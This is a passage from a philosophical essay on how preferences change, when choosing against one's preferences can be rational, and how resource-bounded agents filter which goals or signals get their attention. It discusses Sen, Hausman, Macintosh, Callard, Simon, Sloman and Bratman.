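school: 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8

and she should now prefer the school, although her beliefs about the two jobs are the same as before. The general rule is

W(b) = Σ Q(aᵢ given b) × [V(b and aᵢ) − V(aᵢ) + W(aᵢ)]

V stands for her old desirabilities, W for her new ones and Q for her new probabilities. The aᵢ are the possibilities whose desirability has changed directly, here city and village life, and b is anything else she has to reassess. The difference V(b and aᵢ) − V(aᵢ) is how much desirability b adds to aᵢ, and the rule assumes this stays the same. In the example, neither job adds anything beyond its location, so the difference is zero.

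*Preference change and conservatism* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2013) compares Bradley's model with an earlier AGM-style model by Sven Ove Hansson. It argues that Bradley's model is unrealistic, neglects an important way in which preferences change, and disregards relevant information the agent already has about similarity and incompleteness. Adding comparisons of similarity may not help, because the expanded model's recommendations can be misleading. These criticisms rest partly on a principle of conservatism, according to which an agent should not change her preferences more than she has to.

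The student's case illustrates why incompleteness and similarity matter. The formula requires numbers, but if she has no settled view about law, any number she assigns to it will misdescribe her. The formula also does not account for how many other preferences its answer overturns. A model in Hansson's style selects the smallest adequate change, so it can yield a revision that disturbs less.

Conservatism about preferences makes practical sense, since people plan around them and reconsidering them takes effort. But it is a poor guide to which preferences are worth keeping. Someone may have built a career on an ambition she formed carelessly at fifteen. Giving it up would disrupt much of her life, which is a reason to be careful but does not show that the ambition was a good one.

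Both models start from a change that has already happened. *Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) gives an example that illustrates this limitation. A smoker also wants a healthy life without nagging friends, and believes that smoking will prevent it. She decides that such a life matters more, so she stops, though she still craves cigarettes. After some months the craving turns into an aversion. Her decision to stop resolved a conflict between two things she wanted, and a Humean can easily accept that she had a reason for it. The later aversion may be a basic change, but she did not reason her way to it.

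*The Desire Machine* argues that coherence could not justify most of the changes in desire we think appropriate. An adult's desires are hardly a more coherent version of the ones she had at five, yet growing up isn't a failure of rationality. Coherence is also too easy to achieve, since a person with no desires is perfectly coherent, and Stalin's wish to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other desires. New observations keep tying coherent beliefs to the world, but it is unclear what would do the same for desires.

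If coherence isn't enough, one might judge a change by the desires the agent had before it or by those she has afterwards. According to *The Desire Machine*, judging by the earlier desires makes nearly every change look like a mistake, because someone who stops wanting a thing usually becomes less likely to bring it about. Judging by the later desires justifies changes too easily. It would recommend the desire machine of the title, an operation that makes a person want whatever was going to happen anyway, since all her desires would then be satisfied.

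### Preferences that favour their own replacement

The claim that an agent's earlier desires nearly always give her reason to keep them has important exceptions. Macintosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, studies situations in which an agent can get what she wants only by ceasing to want it. In one, an eccentric will pay a million dollars tonight to anyone who by then wants to drink a poison tomorrow that would make them briefly sick. The payment depends only on having the desire, so someone who hates being sick would benefit from coming to want to be sick.

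His deterrence case is more serious. A ruler with the values of Christ wants as little harm as possible. An enemy will attack unless it expects him to retaliate. But after an attack, retaliation would only add to the harm, so the ruler would not retaliate, and the enemy knows this. If he acquired the values of Dr. Strangelove, who loves violence when provoked, the enemy would not attack and nobody would be hurt. The ruler's wish to minimise harm therefore gives him a reason to give up that wish.

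Suppose the attack would kill 100 people and retaliation another 100. If the ruler keeps his values, the enemy attacks and 100 people die. If he changes them, he will retaliate when deterrence fails, so the expected number of deaths is 200p, where p is the probability of failure. By his original values, he should change them if p is below one half, but not if it is above.

For the deterrent to work, the ruler's new preference for retaliation has to be basic, or at least independent of his old aim of minimising harm. If he wanted to retaliate only to minimise harm, he would stop wanting to once the attack took place, and the threat would not deter anyone who understood him. He must also really have the preference, since the enemy has no reason to expect him to retaliate while he still prefers not to. The case is therefore a counterexample to Hume's conclusion as stated above, because reasoning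 from his existing preferences leads the ruler to adopt a new basic one, even though it does not derive from them in the ordinary way.

Macintosh generalises from such cases. He holds that an agent's preferences are rational only if having different preferences would not satisfy the current ones better. Preferences usually pass this test, because wanting something tends to help an agent get it. For the same reason, many people expect a capable maximiser to protect its goals.

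One might object that the ruler gains nothing from satisfying a wish he no longer has. Macintosh replies that people reasonably buy life insurance so that their families will be secure after they die. The buyer is not there to enjoy the payout or even to go on wanting it, but we don't think buying the policy was pointless. A rational agent tries to bring about the state of affairs she now prefers, and she need not still prefer it, or feel any satisfaction, when it comes.

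Another objection is that the new ruler would be a different person, so the old one would have ceased to exist rather than changed his preferences. Macintosh answers that people are the kind of thing that changes in response to reasons. A man remains the same person when his beliefs change with the evidence, and also when his values change because his earlier values gave him reason to change them. If someone had wiped the ruler's brain and installed Strangelove's values by force, there would be more reason to say that the old ruler was gone.

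The argument is weaker on how the ruler gets from having a reason to change to actually changing. Macintosh thinks the ruler's preferences would adjust automatically once he saw the advantage, much as beliefs adjust to evidence. If they didn't, Macintosh adds, the ruler could take a pill or undergo hypnotherapy. The comparison with belief is doubtful. If someone offers you a million dollars to believe that the moon is made of cheese, you have a reason to acquire the belief but no evidence for it, and most people could not simply start believing it. Similarly, the ruler has learned that a preference for revenge would be useful, but he has learned nothing in favour of revenge itself, which is as bad as he always thought it was.

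A Humean can therefore concede the case without giving up much. The reason for the change came from a preference the ruler already had, as premise 3 requires if we read it broadly enough to include reasons for acquiring preferences. Hume's argument still seems to rule out discovering that something is worth wanting for its own sake.

### Aspiration

Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) argues that people make such discoveries gradually and on purpose. Her central example is a student who takes a class to learn to appreciate classical music. The student does not yet value the music as she hopes to, or she would not need the class. But if she had no idea of its value, she would have no reason to choose music over any other subject she knew nothing about.

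Callard's solution is that the music student acts on what the book calls a proleptic reason, one that the student herself treats as an incomplete version of a better reason she can't yet fully understand. She may go to the concert because she admires her teacher, or because she pictures herself as someone who loves music. She would be embarrassed to give this as her whole reason, because she hopes that the music itself will eventually be reason enough.

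This distinguishes her from a student who only wants a good grade, who knows exactly what he wants before he starts and is satisfied when he gets it. If the aspiring student gets the same grade but still finds the music dull, she will think something has gone wrong. She also differs from Macintosh's ruler, who adopts the new preference as a means to an end and doesn't hope to discover that retaliation was good all along. She hopes to find something in the music that she has so far missed, and Callard thinks we should judge her efforts by the values she is trying to acquire.

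A Humean can describe the same student without proleptic reasons. Suppose she has always wanted her life to include worthwhile pleasures, and believes, on her teacher's word, that music is one of them. Her preference for taking the class then follows from an old preference and a new belief. Her taste may then change much as the smoker's did, with many hours of listening causing her to like music for its own sake. On this description she had a reason to expose herself to music, but she did not adopt the new basic preference for a reason, because the exposure caused it.

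Callard could reply that this leaves out the student's active part in learning to like the music. When a showy piece appeals to her at once, the student may suspect that she is enjoying the wrong thing, and listen again for what her teacher hears. At each stage, she seems to use her partial sense of what is good in the music to correct her responses. Her wish for worthwhile pleasures cannot guide these corrections, since it is equally compatible with learning to love wine or chess.

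The Humean can answer this too, because three descriptions of the student are consistent with Hume's premises. She may have picked up beliefs from her teacher about what good listeners enjoy, and be training herself to enjoy the same things. Her partial sense of the music's value may already be a weak basic preference, which practice strengthens. Or, as de Font-Reaulx's evidentialism suggests, she may be finding out how far music contributes to a basic value that was fixed from the start.

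The question is whether the student can be wrong about music, and not merely differ from her teacher or her later self. Her later approval isn't enough to show that she has got it right. A recruit who works hard to acquire a cult's outlook may also end up grateful for the change, and the person who leaves the desire machine is more satisfied than either of them. If some things really are worth wanting, as the account of fitting desire in *The Desire Machine* holds, then the student may have learned something and the recruit may have been misled. Without such a standard, Callard has described well how people change themselves, and shown that they often act on reasons they can't fully state, but she hasn't shown that their new basic preferences are better founded than their old ones.

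### Paying to go back and forth

According to another argument, which concerns the stability of preferences rather than their content, an agent whose preferences keep changing can be exploited even if those preferences are transitive at every moment.

Suppose a woman has a ticket for trip A, which leaves on Friday, but on Monday she prefers trip B. A trader offers to swap her ticket for a trip B ticket if she pays 1 dollar, and she accepts. On Tuesday she prefers A again, as the trader knew she would, and she pays another dollar to swap back. She now has the ticket she started with and is 2 dollars poorer. If the same thing happens on Wednesday and Thursday, she will have lost 4 dollars by Friday.

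| | Ticket | Money spent |
|---|---|---|
| Before Monday's swap | A | 0 |
| After Monday's swap | B | 1 |
| After Tuesday's swap | A | 2 |

She is worse off by both Monday's and Tuesday's preferences, because on each day she would rather have ticket A and her 2 dollars than ticket A alone. This makes the argument stronger than a complaint that her later preferences conflict with her earlier ones.

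The argument applies only when the agent gets nothing of value between the swaps. The trips are still in the future, so she gets nothing from either one before she swaps it. If A and B were coats, and she wore each on the day she preferred it, she would have got something for her money. People who hire a warm coat for the winter and return it in spring finish with no coat and less money, but we don't think they have been exploited. Similarly, a forager that spends effort going from sugar to salt and back benefits from each food when it needs it.

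It also assumes that she ignores what she knows about herself. If she can predict on Monday that she will swap back on Tuesday, she can see that buying ticket B will leave her with A and 2 dollars less than if she refused, so she should refuse even by Monday's preferences. She could also buy B and prevent the second swap, which would be worth paying for if she cared enough about B. Her preferences can therefore reverse every day without her losing anything, if she takes the reversals into account when she trades.

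Many changes of preference give a trader no way to exploit her. If she moves from A to B once and stays there, she pays 1 dollar and gets the trip she now prefers. If her preferences reverse but nobody could have predicted it, the trader has no reliable way to profit, and she had no information that should have made her refuse the first swap. She may still end up 2 dollars poorer by bad luck, but so may someone whose basic preferences never change. A man who sells his umbrella when the forecast is good and buys one back at a higher price when it turns bad has lost money because his beliefs changed, and he need not have been irrational. The exploitation argument therefore counts against acting on reversals that one could have foreseen, but it gives no general reason to resist new preferences.

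It also doesn't settle what an agent should do when she foresees a single, lasting change in her preferences. Macintosh imagines someone who wants to spend all his money on films and knows that at fifty he will wish he had bought a house. He cannot satisfy both preferences, and he cannot hold both rankings at once. Macintosh concludes that the man has no general duty to choose as if he already had his future preferences, unless he now cares about satisfying them. The woman with the tickets loses by both of her rankings, but whatever this man does, he will be better off by one of his and worse off by the other.

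Wolfgang Spohn, whose examples Cadilhac and colleagues discuss, described two people who each foresee that they may change their minds. One is excited about an expensive holiday. She can book it now or wait until morning, when there is a 50% chance that she will no longer think it worth the price. The other is at a market where he is sure that nothing is worth buying. He can ignore the hawkers, or listen and run a 50% risk that they will persuade him to buy something. The two decision trees have the same structure, probabilities and payoffs. Yet it seems sensible for her to wait, giving her later preference a chance to replace her present one, and for him to ignore the hawkers.

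Cadilhac and colleagues explain the difference by a more general preference for not being impulsive. That preference concerns what kind of agent to be, so it does not belong among the final outcomes of the tree. This explanation fits both cases, but it leaves open why we count the excitement and the sales talk as sources of impulse and a night's sleep as a cure. The obvious answer is that people tend to judge prices better when they are rested than when they are excited or under pressure to buy. If so, she has a reason to trust one of her foreseen preferences more than another, based on how each would come about.

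## Acting against an established preference

The woman who waits until morning to book her holiday will then act on whichever preference she has. But people also seem to make counter-preferential choices, in which they choose one option while still preferring another that is available. If people make such choices for good reasons, the selection claim has examples that don't depend on anyone's basic preferences changing.

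Messerli and Reuter give an everyday example in *Decisions Against Preferences*. You have agreed to help a colleague move furniture at ten in the morning. At eight, on a warm summer day, friends invite you to the lake. You would rather go with them, but you help your colleague.

You haven't changed your mind, because you still want to go to the lake. Breaking a habit is also different from acting against a preference. Someone who always walks to work but takes the bus in a storm breaks her routine because she prefers to stay dry.

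Weakness of will is harder to separate from counter-preferential choice. The philosopher Donald Davidson defined a weak-willed action as one that a person does intentionally while believing that another option is open to him and judging that option to be better, all things considered. A typical case is a man who thinks it better to stay faithful to his girlfriend but tries to seduce his flatmate. If you keep a promise despite judging the lake to be the better option, you also fit the definition, but it would be odd to call you weak. Both choices are counter-preferential, so the term doesn't settle whether the person acted foolishly.

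### Sen on commitment

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, objects to the way economists infer preferences from choices. If preferring x to y just means choosing x when y is available, nobody can choose against a preference. Anyone who chooses consistently then counts as maximising her own utility, whether she is an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant. Sen argues that there are ways to find out what people want besides observing their choices, and that a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare is only one.

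Amartya Sen distinguishes two ways of caring about others. In sympathy, another person's good or bad fortune affects your own welfare, so you gain by helping them. In commitment, you do what you think is right even though another option would be better for you.

In one of his illustrations, two boys, here called Ali and Ben, find a large apple and a small one. Ali tells Ben to choose, and Ben takes the large one. When Ali complains, Ben asks which he would have taken. Ali says the small one, and Ben replies that Ali has no reason to complain, since that is the one he got. Ben would be right if Ali would have taken the small apple out of sympathy. But Ali's annoyance suggests that he wanted the large apple and would have left it for Ben only out of politeness.

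A single ranking of the apples can't show both what Ali wants and what he thinks he should take. The economist John Harsanyi had already described each person as having two rankings, one ethical and one subjective. The blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains that Sen thought this an advance, but that it offers no way to choose when the two conflict. Sen proposed that people also rank their rankings. Ali might have one ranking based on appetite and another based on good manners, and place the one based on manners higher. This ranking of rankings expresses a moral judgement, which he can hold even when he acts on his appetite.

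According to Peacock's *Conclusion*, Sen also stresses that people who cooperate can better satisfy their true preferences if they act on a moral rule. Suppose you are one of two farmers who share a well that is running low. The numbers below show how much you want each outcome.

| | The other farmer holds back | The other farmer pumps freely |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 2 | 0 |
| You pump freely | 3 | 1 |

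Whatever the other farmer does, you get 1 more by pumping freely. But you each get only 1 if you both follow your preferences, compared with 2 if you both act as though you preferred restraint. Restraint is better only if the other farmer holds back too, because a farmer who holds back alone gets 0. If you hold back only because you fear retaliation next season, you are still following your preferences.

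Ranking one's own preferences is less helpful when that higher-order ranking can change too. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, considers someone who values her friends and charity work above raising a child, and is glad to be that sort of person. If she adopts a child, she will probably come to value parenthood more and be glad of that instead, so she has to decide which higher-order preference to consult. Pettigrew also asks why the higher-order preference should take priority at all, since a man who wishes he didn't enjoy gossip could give up the wish instead of the gossip.

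### Hausman's reply

Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, argues that commitments belong among a person's preferences. Economists use preferences to explain and predict choices. If Jill's moral commitments affected what she did but were not part of her preferences, her preferences would not determine her choices. So he concludes that preferences, in the economist's sense, must rank options by everything the agent considers relevant. Suppose you keep a promise to move furniture when you would have enjoyed going to the lake more. On this definition you preferred moving the furniture, because your enjoyment of the lake was only one of the things you considered.

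Hausman allows for preferences that aren't self-interested. In his example, Abigail prefers that the Republicans win the Senate while rightly believing that the result won't affect her interests. He doesn't define preference by choice, since a person who prefers x may take y because she wrongly believes that x is unavailable. He treats the rule that preferences determine choices as an idealisation with many exceptions. On his view, a weak-willed person can therefore act against a preference, but someone acting from commitment normally doesn't. *What Preferences Really Are* (Angner 2018) rejects Hausman's definition and argues that economists don't need an explicit one.

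Messerli and Reuter ran two online surveys to test one part of the dispute, whether a promise can influence a choice directly, without first changing the person's overall ranking. In the first, 115 people considered either the furniture case, with a colleague or an acquaintance, or a choice between a beach holiday and a city holiday. They rated the value of each option from 0 to 10, all things considered, and then said what they would do. Of those who said they would move the furniture, about 31% had rated the lake higher. The pattern of answers differed significantly from that in the holiday group, whose choice involved no promise.

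Perhaps these people had rated only how enjoyable each option would be. Messerli and Reuter therefore told the 98 people in their second survey beforehand that a rating should take account of every positive and negative aspect of an option. The result hardly changed. Of those who would help an acquaintance, 37% had rated the lake higher, as had 26% of those who would help a colleague.

However, the explanation used the example of a trip to Europe and listed considerations like good food, jet lag and a missed meeting at work. These all concern how the trip would go for the traveller, and none is a duty to somebody else. A participant could therefore follow the example closely and still leave the promise out of the rating. Hausman could then say that the ratings were not total evaluations, and so were not preferences in his sense. The surveys are better evidence that people ordinarily distinguish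 what they value from what they would do, which is the distinction Sen wanted to preserve.

Sen and Hausman can agree about everything the furniture mover does and feels, but what one may infer from it depends on how preference is defined. On Hausman's definition, satisfying someone's preferences need not make him better off, so an economist can't conclude that the mover gained from his morning's work. Acting against a preference can be sensible on a narrower definition that leaves out commitments, but on Hausman's it means acting against everything one takes to matter, which looks much more like a failing.

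The selection claim is compatible with either definition. If a preference already takes the promise into account, the promise doesn't override it, but the agent still had to weigh the promise against the lake to form the preference. Hausman says that economists leave this weighing "off-stage" and start from preferences. His definition therefore moves the conflict from choice to preference formation, which may or may not involve a priority signal.

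### Five minutes online

The problem can also arise without commitments to other people. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a woman who has worked all morning would like to spend five minutes on social media. She knows that once she is online she will want to stay for thirty, and that she will regret it afterwards.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00, before logging on | Five minutes | None | Thirty minutes |
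| 1:05, if online | Thirty minutes | Five minutes | None |
| 1:31, after logging off | Five minutes | None | Thirty minutes |

If she does what she most prefers at each moment, she logs on at 1:00, stays on at 1:05, and ends up with the outcome she considers worst both before and after.

She could plan around the change, a strategy that decision theorists call sophisticated choice. She predicts that she will stay online if she logs on, so she treats logging on as a choice of thirty minutes and decides against it. She never acts against a preference, because she could not expect to stop after five minutes. But she ends up with her second choice, staying offline. She could do better by installing an app that logs her off after five minutes, if it isn't too much trouble.

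According to resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended, she should log on and then log off at 1:05 as planned, which gets her exactly what she wanted. Logging off is a counter-preferential choice, because by 1:05 she would rather stay.

Suppose that at 1:00 she gives five minutes online a value of 10, no time online 6, and thirty minutes 0, and that using the app would subtract 1. If she thinks she will keep to her plan with probability q, the plan has an expected value of 10q. It is better than staying offline only if q is above 0.6, and better than using the app, which leaves her with 9, only if q is above 0.9. If she overestimates q, she may rely on her resolve when the app or staying offline would have been better.

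The best argument for resolve is that agents who have it do better. If two people have the same preferences at every time in the table, the resolute one will be better off by the standards of both 1:00 and 1:31, without paying for an app. The sophisticated chooser can reply that this is a reason to want to be resolute, but that a person still needs a reason to log off at 1:05, when she prefers to stay and no longer has the preferences that the plan suits.

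Pettigrew objects that resolute choice also seems to make it irrational ever to form new preferences and act on them. Someone who planned her whole life at twenty would have to follow that plan at sixty. Under a more modest rule, a person would have to keep to a plan only if she foresaw the change in her preferences, expects it to be brief, and expects to disown it afterwards. (New information, such as a message at 1:04 that a friend needs help, raises separate questions about when to reconsider a plan.) The modest rule handles the social media case without binding the sixty-year-old, but it still assumes that the social media user's preferences at 1:00 and 1:31 have more authority than her preference at 1:05.

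One might defend that assumption by saying that the wish to stay online is an urge and not part of her true self. Her true preference then never changes, and logging off is not counter-preferential. Like Hausman's treatment of commitment, this defence removes the conflict by how it defines "preference". It is persuasive for social media, but much less so for the new parent, whose later love for her child is about as much her own as her earlier wish for free evenings.

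### The self-torturer

In the social media case, the woman's preferences change and then change back. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou argues that people whose preferences never change may also have to act against them. One of her main examples is Warren Quinn's 1990 puzzle of the self-torturer.

The self-torturer wears a device that delivers an electric current, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never move down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he always prefers to move up and take the money. At 1,000 he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would give it all back to return to 0.

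His preferences form a circle, like the stamp collector's. No set of utilities for the settings can match them, because numbers that rise at every step can't end lower than they began. The usual view is that such preferences are irrational. In *Choosing Well* (2023), Andreou instead accepts the preferences but denies that he should always act on them.

According to Andreou, people compare options and also sort them into categories such as "good", "okay" and "terrible". The self-torturer would call the low settings good and the highest ones terrible, but the boundaries are vague, and no single step clearly takes him from one category to the next. If he considers one step at a time, he therefore never finds a reason to stop. Andreou's solution is for him to assess the whole series of choices. He shouldn't end up in a worse category than he could have, so he has to stop somewhere in the good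 range, and wherever he stops, he will be refusing a step he prefers to take.

Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, agrees that the agent may have to act against a preference, but doubts that the categories are necessary, because a rule that mentions only preferences is enough if the agent may apply it to a whole series of choices. The rule is never to end up with a "covered" option. Option A covers option B if the agent prefers A to B and also prefers A to everything she prefers B to.

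The stamp collector, who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, illustrates the rule. She can keep A for nothing, stop at C after paying 10 cents, stop at B after paying 20 cents in total, or get A back after paying 30. Keeping A covers getting A back for 30 cents, because she prefers it both to that outcome and to B, the only outcome she likes less than the 30-cent A. Nothing covers any of the other three outcomes. For example, C doesn't cover keeping A, even though she prefers C, because she prefers A to B but doesn't prefer C to B. The rule therefore allows her to keep A or stop at C or B, but not to pay 30 cents to get A back.

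The same rule stops the self-torturer from ending up in agony. A setting with a good deal of money and little pain covers the highest setting, because he prefers it both to the highest setting and to any of the nearly unbearable ones just below. To follow the rule, he has to refuse a step at some point, even though he would prefer to take it. Thoma points out that this is less peculiar than it sounds. Even if the collector could choose freely among the three stamps, she would have to take one while preferring another, because her preferences are circular.

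Many decision theorists would resist the idea that acting against an established preference can be rational, because they think rationality concerns only what an agent should do at a given moment. At setting 300, the self-torturer is choosing between 300 and 301, and he prefers 301. The same is true at 999, so this view gives him no reason to stop before he reaches a result he rejects, unless he changes his preferences or finds a way to bind himself. If he instead decides in advance to stop at 300, he can't explain why he chose 300 rather than 301, so he will need something like resolve to keep to a partly arbitrary limit.

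Thoma also questions whether preferences among options are what rational choice should ultimately serve. People usually begin deliberating with attitudes to particular features, such as wanting less pain and more money, and only later form a preference between whole options. They can make mistakes in doing so. Someone might come to prefer A with less money to A with more, even though she values money and sees no other relevant difference between them. She should then ignore that preference. Thoma thinks Andreou's categories can be mistaken in the same way, since they too are summaries of what a person cares about. On this account, a counter-preferential choice can correct a bad summary by drawing on concerns the agent already has.

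### Huckleberry Finn

A considered judgement can be a bad summary too. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), the philosopher Nomy Arpaly discusses Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping someone escape slavery is stealing from their owner. His conscience troubles him, and he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Two armed men looking for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't. He says the man is white, and afterwards blames himself for being weak.

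By Davidson's definition Huck may well be weak-willed, but he does better than he would have done by following his judgement. Arpaly thinks he also deserves credit for it. During their journey Huck has talked with Jim, heard about his hopes and fears, and come to see him as a person much like himself. This is why Huck is so reluctant to betray Jim, although he never concludes that his beliefs about slavery are wrong. On her reading, Huck responds to the facts that make it right to protect Jim, and his considered judgement leaves those facts out.

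Arpaly makes a similar argument about a case that raises no moral question. A student named Emily believes that she should finish her doctorate in chemistry, but grows restless and unhappy. The work doesn't suit her talents, and she has little in common with the people who thrive in it. She has noticed all this but doesn't take it into account when she thinks about her career. If she leaves, she will be acting against her judgement, but for good reasons.

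A less flattering possibility is that Huck was reluctant simply because he was fond of Jim, and would have been equally unwilling to give up a friend who had committed a murder. Deciding between the explanations would require knowing how Huck would have acted in other circumstances, which Twain's story doesn't settle. If he would have protected a stranger in Jim's position, or would have stopped protecting Jim on learning that he meant to harm someone, then his reluctance depended on more than friendship.

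Feelings can also mislead. An employer may judge that two applicants are equally good and then reject one because her accent makes him uneasy. Like Huck, he acts on a feeling that his judgement leaves out, but he would do better to ignore it. If Arpaly is right, Huck's feeling differs from the employer's because it comes from good evidence about Jim.

Huck plausibly responds to a signal that his judgement misses, but it need not be a priority signal. His upbringing gave him an estimate of how bad it would be to help Jim escape, and his days on the raft gave him an estimate of how bad it would be to betray him. Perhaps the second estimate was stronger when the men questioned him. Showing that a priority signal was involved would require evidence that something besides the strength of the two estimates decided between them, and Huck, who narrates the novel, reports only that he lacked the nerve.

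## How an agent selects the signals it responds to

Huckleberry Finn's considered judgement left out most of what he had noticed about Jim. Every agent's judgement leaves things out, because weighing an input takes time and new inputs keep arriving. A woman reading in a park could attend to the traffic, the weather, her hunger, a barking dog and an unpaid bill, but if she weighed each of them she would never finish a page. But if the dog runs at her, she has to notice at once. Examining every input to find out which ones deserve attention would take the time she is trying to save, so she needs a quicker way to pick out the few that should change what she is doing.

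Whatever picks them out is a natural candidate for a priority signal, unless reward maximisation would have set it up anyway.

### Simon's interrupts

Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, describes a mind that does roughly one thing at a time. It can handle only a few items within a tenth of a second, so anything complicated takes a long sequence of small steps. Goals organise these steps into a hierarchy. For example, to reach the 1400 block, a person repeatedly walks a block and crosses an intersection, and walking a block consists of alternating left and right steps. Each routine ends when the person achieves its goal, comes close enough, runs out of time, or has tried everything available.

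Herbert Simon points out that such a mind can still serve many needs. One goal can include several criteria. A speaker who wants to inform her listeners may also want to please them, so a frown can change her next sentence without interrupting anything. Needs can also queue. If she gets thirsty during the talk, she can drink afterwards.

Queuing works only if meeting all the needs takes a small part of the available time, and if each need arises early enough. Suppose an animal can survive 60 hours without water and may take 12 hours to find some. It has to start looking by hour 48. If it never interrupts a task, and a task can last 10 hours, its thirst has to join the queue by hour 38. Queuing can't protect the animal from a falling branch, because there is no time for such a margin.

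Simon therefore adds an interrupt system. Some process must keep checking for important conditions alongside the main task and be able to suspend that task, which the agent may later resume or abandon. Hunger and thirst each grow with the hours of deprivation and interrupt once they pass a threshold, so the thirsty animal can continue its task until hour 48. Sudden or intense events also interrupt, and so do memories, as when a thought makes someone anxious. Simon connects much of emotional behaviour with this system. It is usually adaptive, but a stimulus that keeps interrupting may also disrupt the response to it.

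A drive that crosses its threshold looks very like a priority signal. Thirst, for example, replaces the goal of building a nest without the animal first working out that water now matters more. But a drive can take priority over the current goal without taking priority over reward, since a programmer could choose a reward maximiser's thresholds so that its interrupts increase its reward over the long run.

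Experience also changes what interrupts an agent. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off her conversation to pay attention to the road. With practice, balancing becomes part of what she is doing, and the road interrupts her less. People also learn new cues, such as the reactions in a listener that should make them stop talking.

A defender of the sufficiency claim would say that reward teaches agents which signals to respond to. But Simon thinks learning requires only knowledge of results, and that reward and punishment serve to install and replace goals. A hungry rat can learn where in a maze it will get a shock, because the shock draws its attention. Simon predicts that a hungrier rat would be harder to interrupt and would learn less about things like the shock. But that result wouldn't refute the sufficiency claim, because a reward maximiser with limited attention might also learn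 less about shocks when food mattered more to it.

### Motives that compete for attention

Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, also trace emotions to conflicts within an agent that has many motives. When something fulfils or violates one motive, or triggers a process that generates new ones, it can disturb the agent's pursuit of the others. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) group this account with Simon's as "conflict theories", which explain emotions as disturbances that accompany interruptions and clashes between goals.

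Aaron Sloman later gave a more precise account of the competition for attention. In *A proposal for a study of motive processing*, Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) describe an agent that generates a goal when it detects a problem or an opportunity. The goal has a degree of "insistence", a quick and rough measure of how important and urgent it is. A filter lets the agent consider the goal only if its insistence reaches a threshold, and the agent may still reject the goal after considering it.

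The threshold a signal must pass to get an agent's attention can vary. The thought of an unpaid bill may not get through while a driver is joining a motorway, though it would at a red light. The filter also makes mistakes. It can let through a ringing phone, which is insistent but usually unimportant, and miss a tyre that is slowly losing air, which is important but hardly insistent. Estimating importance more carefully would reduce these mistakes, but it would use up attention that the filter is meant to save.

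Insistence serves as the priority signal here, but it determines only what the agent thinks about. Someone can find it hard to stop thinking about an insult and still conclude that it isn't worth answering. So an agent can rank its goals differently for attention than for action, and one that could change neither ranking would be controlled by whichever goal was most insistent.

Sloman's later work also counts against a simple version of the selection claim. *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?* (Sloman, 1996) describes purely reactive systems, which respond as soon as a trigger occurs unless another mechanism inhibits the response. Such systems, which may include insects, can't compare possible actions before performing them, but one circuit can suppress another, which settles conflicts by what Sloman calls "relatively unintelligent" means. Selecting among signals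 is therefore not enough for intelligence. A defender of the selection claim could reply that intelligent agents can also assess how well they select, and change how they do it when it goes wrong.

### Plans as filters

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) uses an agent's plans to limit what it has to think about. The paper starts from the premise that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely its assumptions are to go out of date, because the world may change in the meantime. For example, a woman who has decided to attend a meeting at one o'clock no longer has to work out what to do at one, only how to get there.

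An agent's plans can leave details open. If she intends to buy a book but hasn't decided how to pay, spending all her cash on lunch doesn't conflict with her plan. It would conflict if she had already decided to pay in cash.

When a new option comes up, a compatibility filter checks it against the woman's plans, while an override mechanism checks whether it meets any of the conditions that warrant reconsidering a plan. If the option fits her plans, she deliberates about it. She weighs a conflicting option against what she had planned only if it meets one of those conditions. Her morning can illustrate the five possible results.

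| New option | Fits her plans | Triggers an override | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a sandwich on the way | Yes | Does not matter | She considers it |
| Collecting her sick son from school | No | Yes | She considers it and misses the meeting |
| Seeing a visiting client at one | No | Yes | She considers it and keeps to her plan |
| Going to a sale that ends at two | No | No | She ignores it, and would have refused anyway |
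| Meeting an old friend who leaves at two | No | No | She ignores it, but would have gone if she had thought about it |

She wastes time on the client and misses a chance to see her friend. If she made the override more sensitive, she would miss less but spend more of the morning reconsidering. Even a change of plan that improves matters may not be worth the time it takes.

The filter also has to take much less computation than the deliberation it saves. Bratman and colleagues suggest checking only for simple conflicts, such as two activities that overlap in time. They accept that a quick filter may be "leaky", letting through options that conflict, or "clogged", blocking some that don't.

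The override condition is the closest thing to a priority signal in this design, but it only reopens a question that the plan had closed. The agent's beliefs and desires then settle that question. This also helps explain how the woman in the previous section, who planned to log off social media at 1:05, can ignore a suggested video that conflicts with her plan and still respond to a message that a friend needs help. Because reconsidering takes time, she has a reason not to reopen the plan every minute. That gives her less reason to log off if she has already reconsidered and finds that she would rather stay.

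### Bold and cautious agents

How readily an agent should reconsider is partly an experimental question. *Introducing The Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presents a simulated world for studying it. A robot moves around a grid one square at a time, avoiding obstacles and pushing tiles into holes to score points. Holes are worth different amounts, and they appear and disappear while the robot is thinking and moving. The experimenter can adjust both the world and the robot.

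The robot has a filter and an override of the kind Bratman and colleagues proposed. While filling one hole, it considers another only if the second is worth more by at least a set margin. With a margin of 20 points, for example, a robot filling a 50-point hole would ignore one worth 65 but consider one worth 80. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesised that the best strategy for reconsidering would depend largely on the environment.

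David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested this in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). They used a simpler version without tiles, in which the agent scores by reaching a hole. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest score available to it, and varied how many steps an agent took before planning again. The boldest agents finished each plan before making another, while the most cautious planned again after every step.

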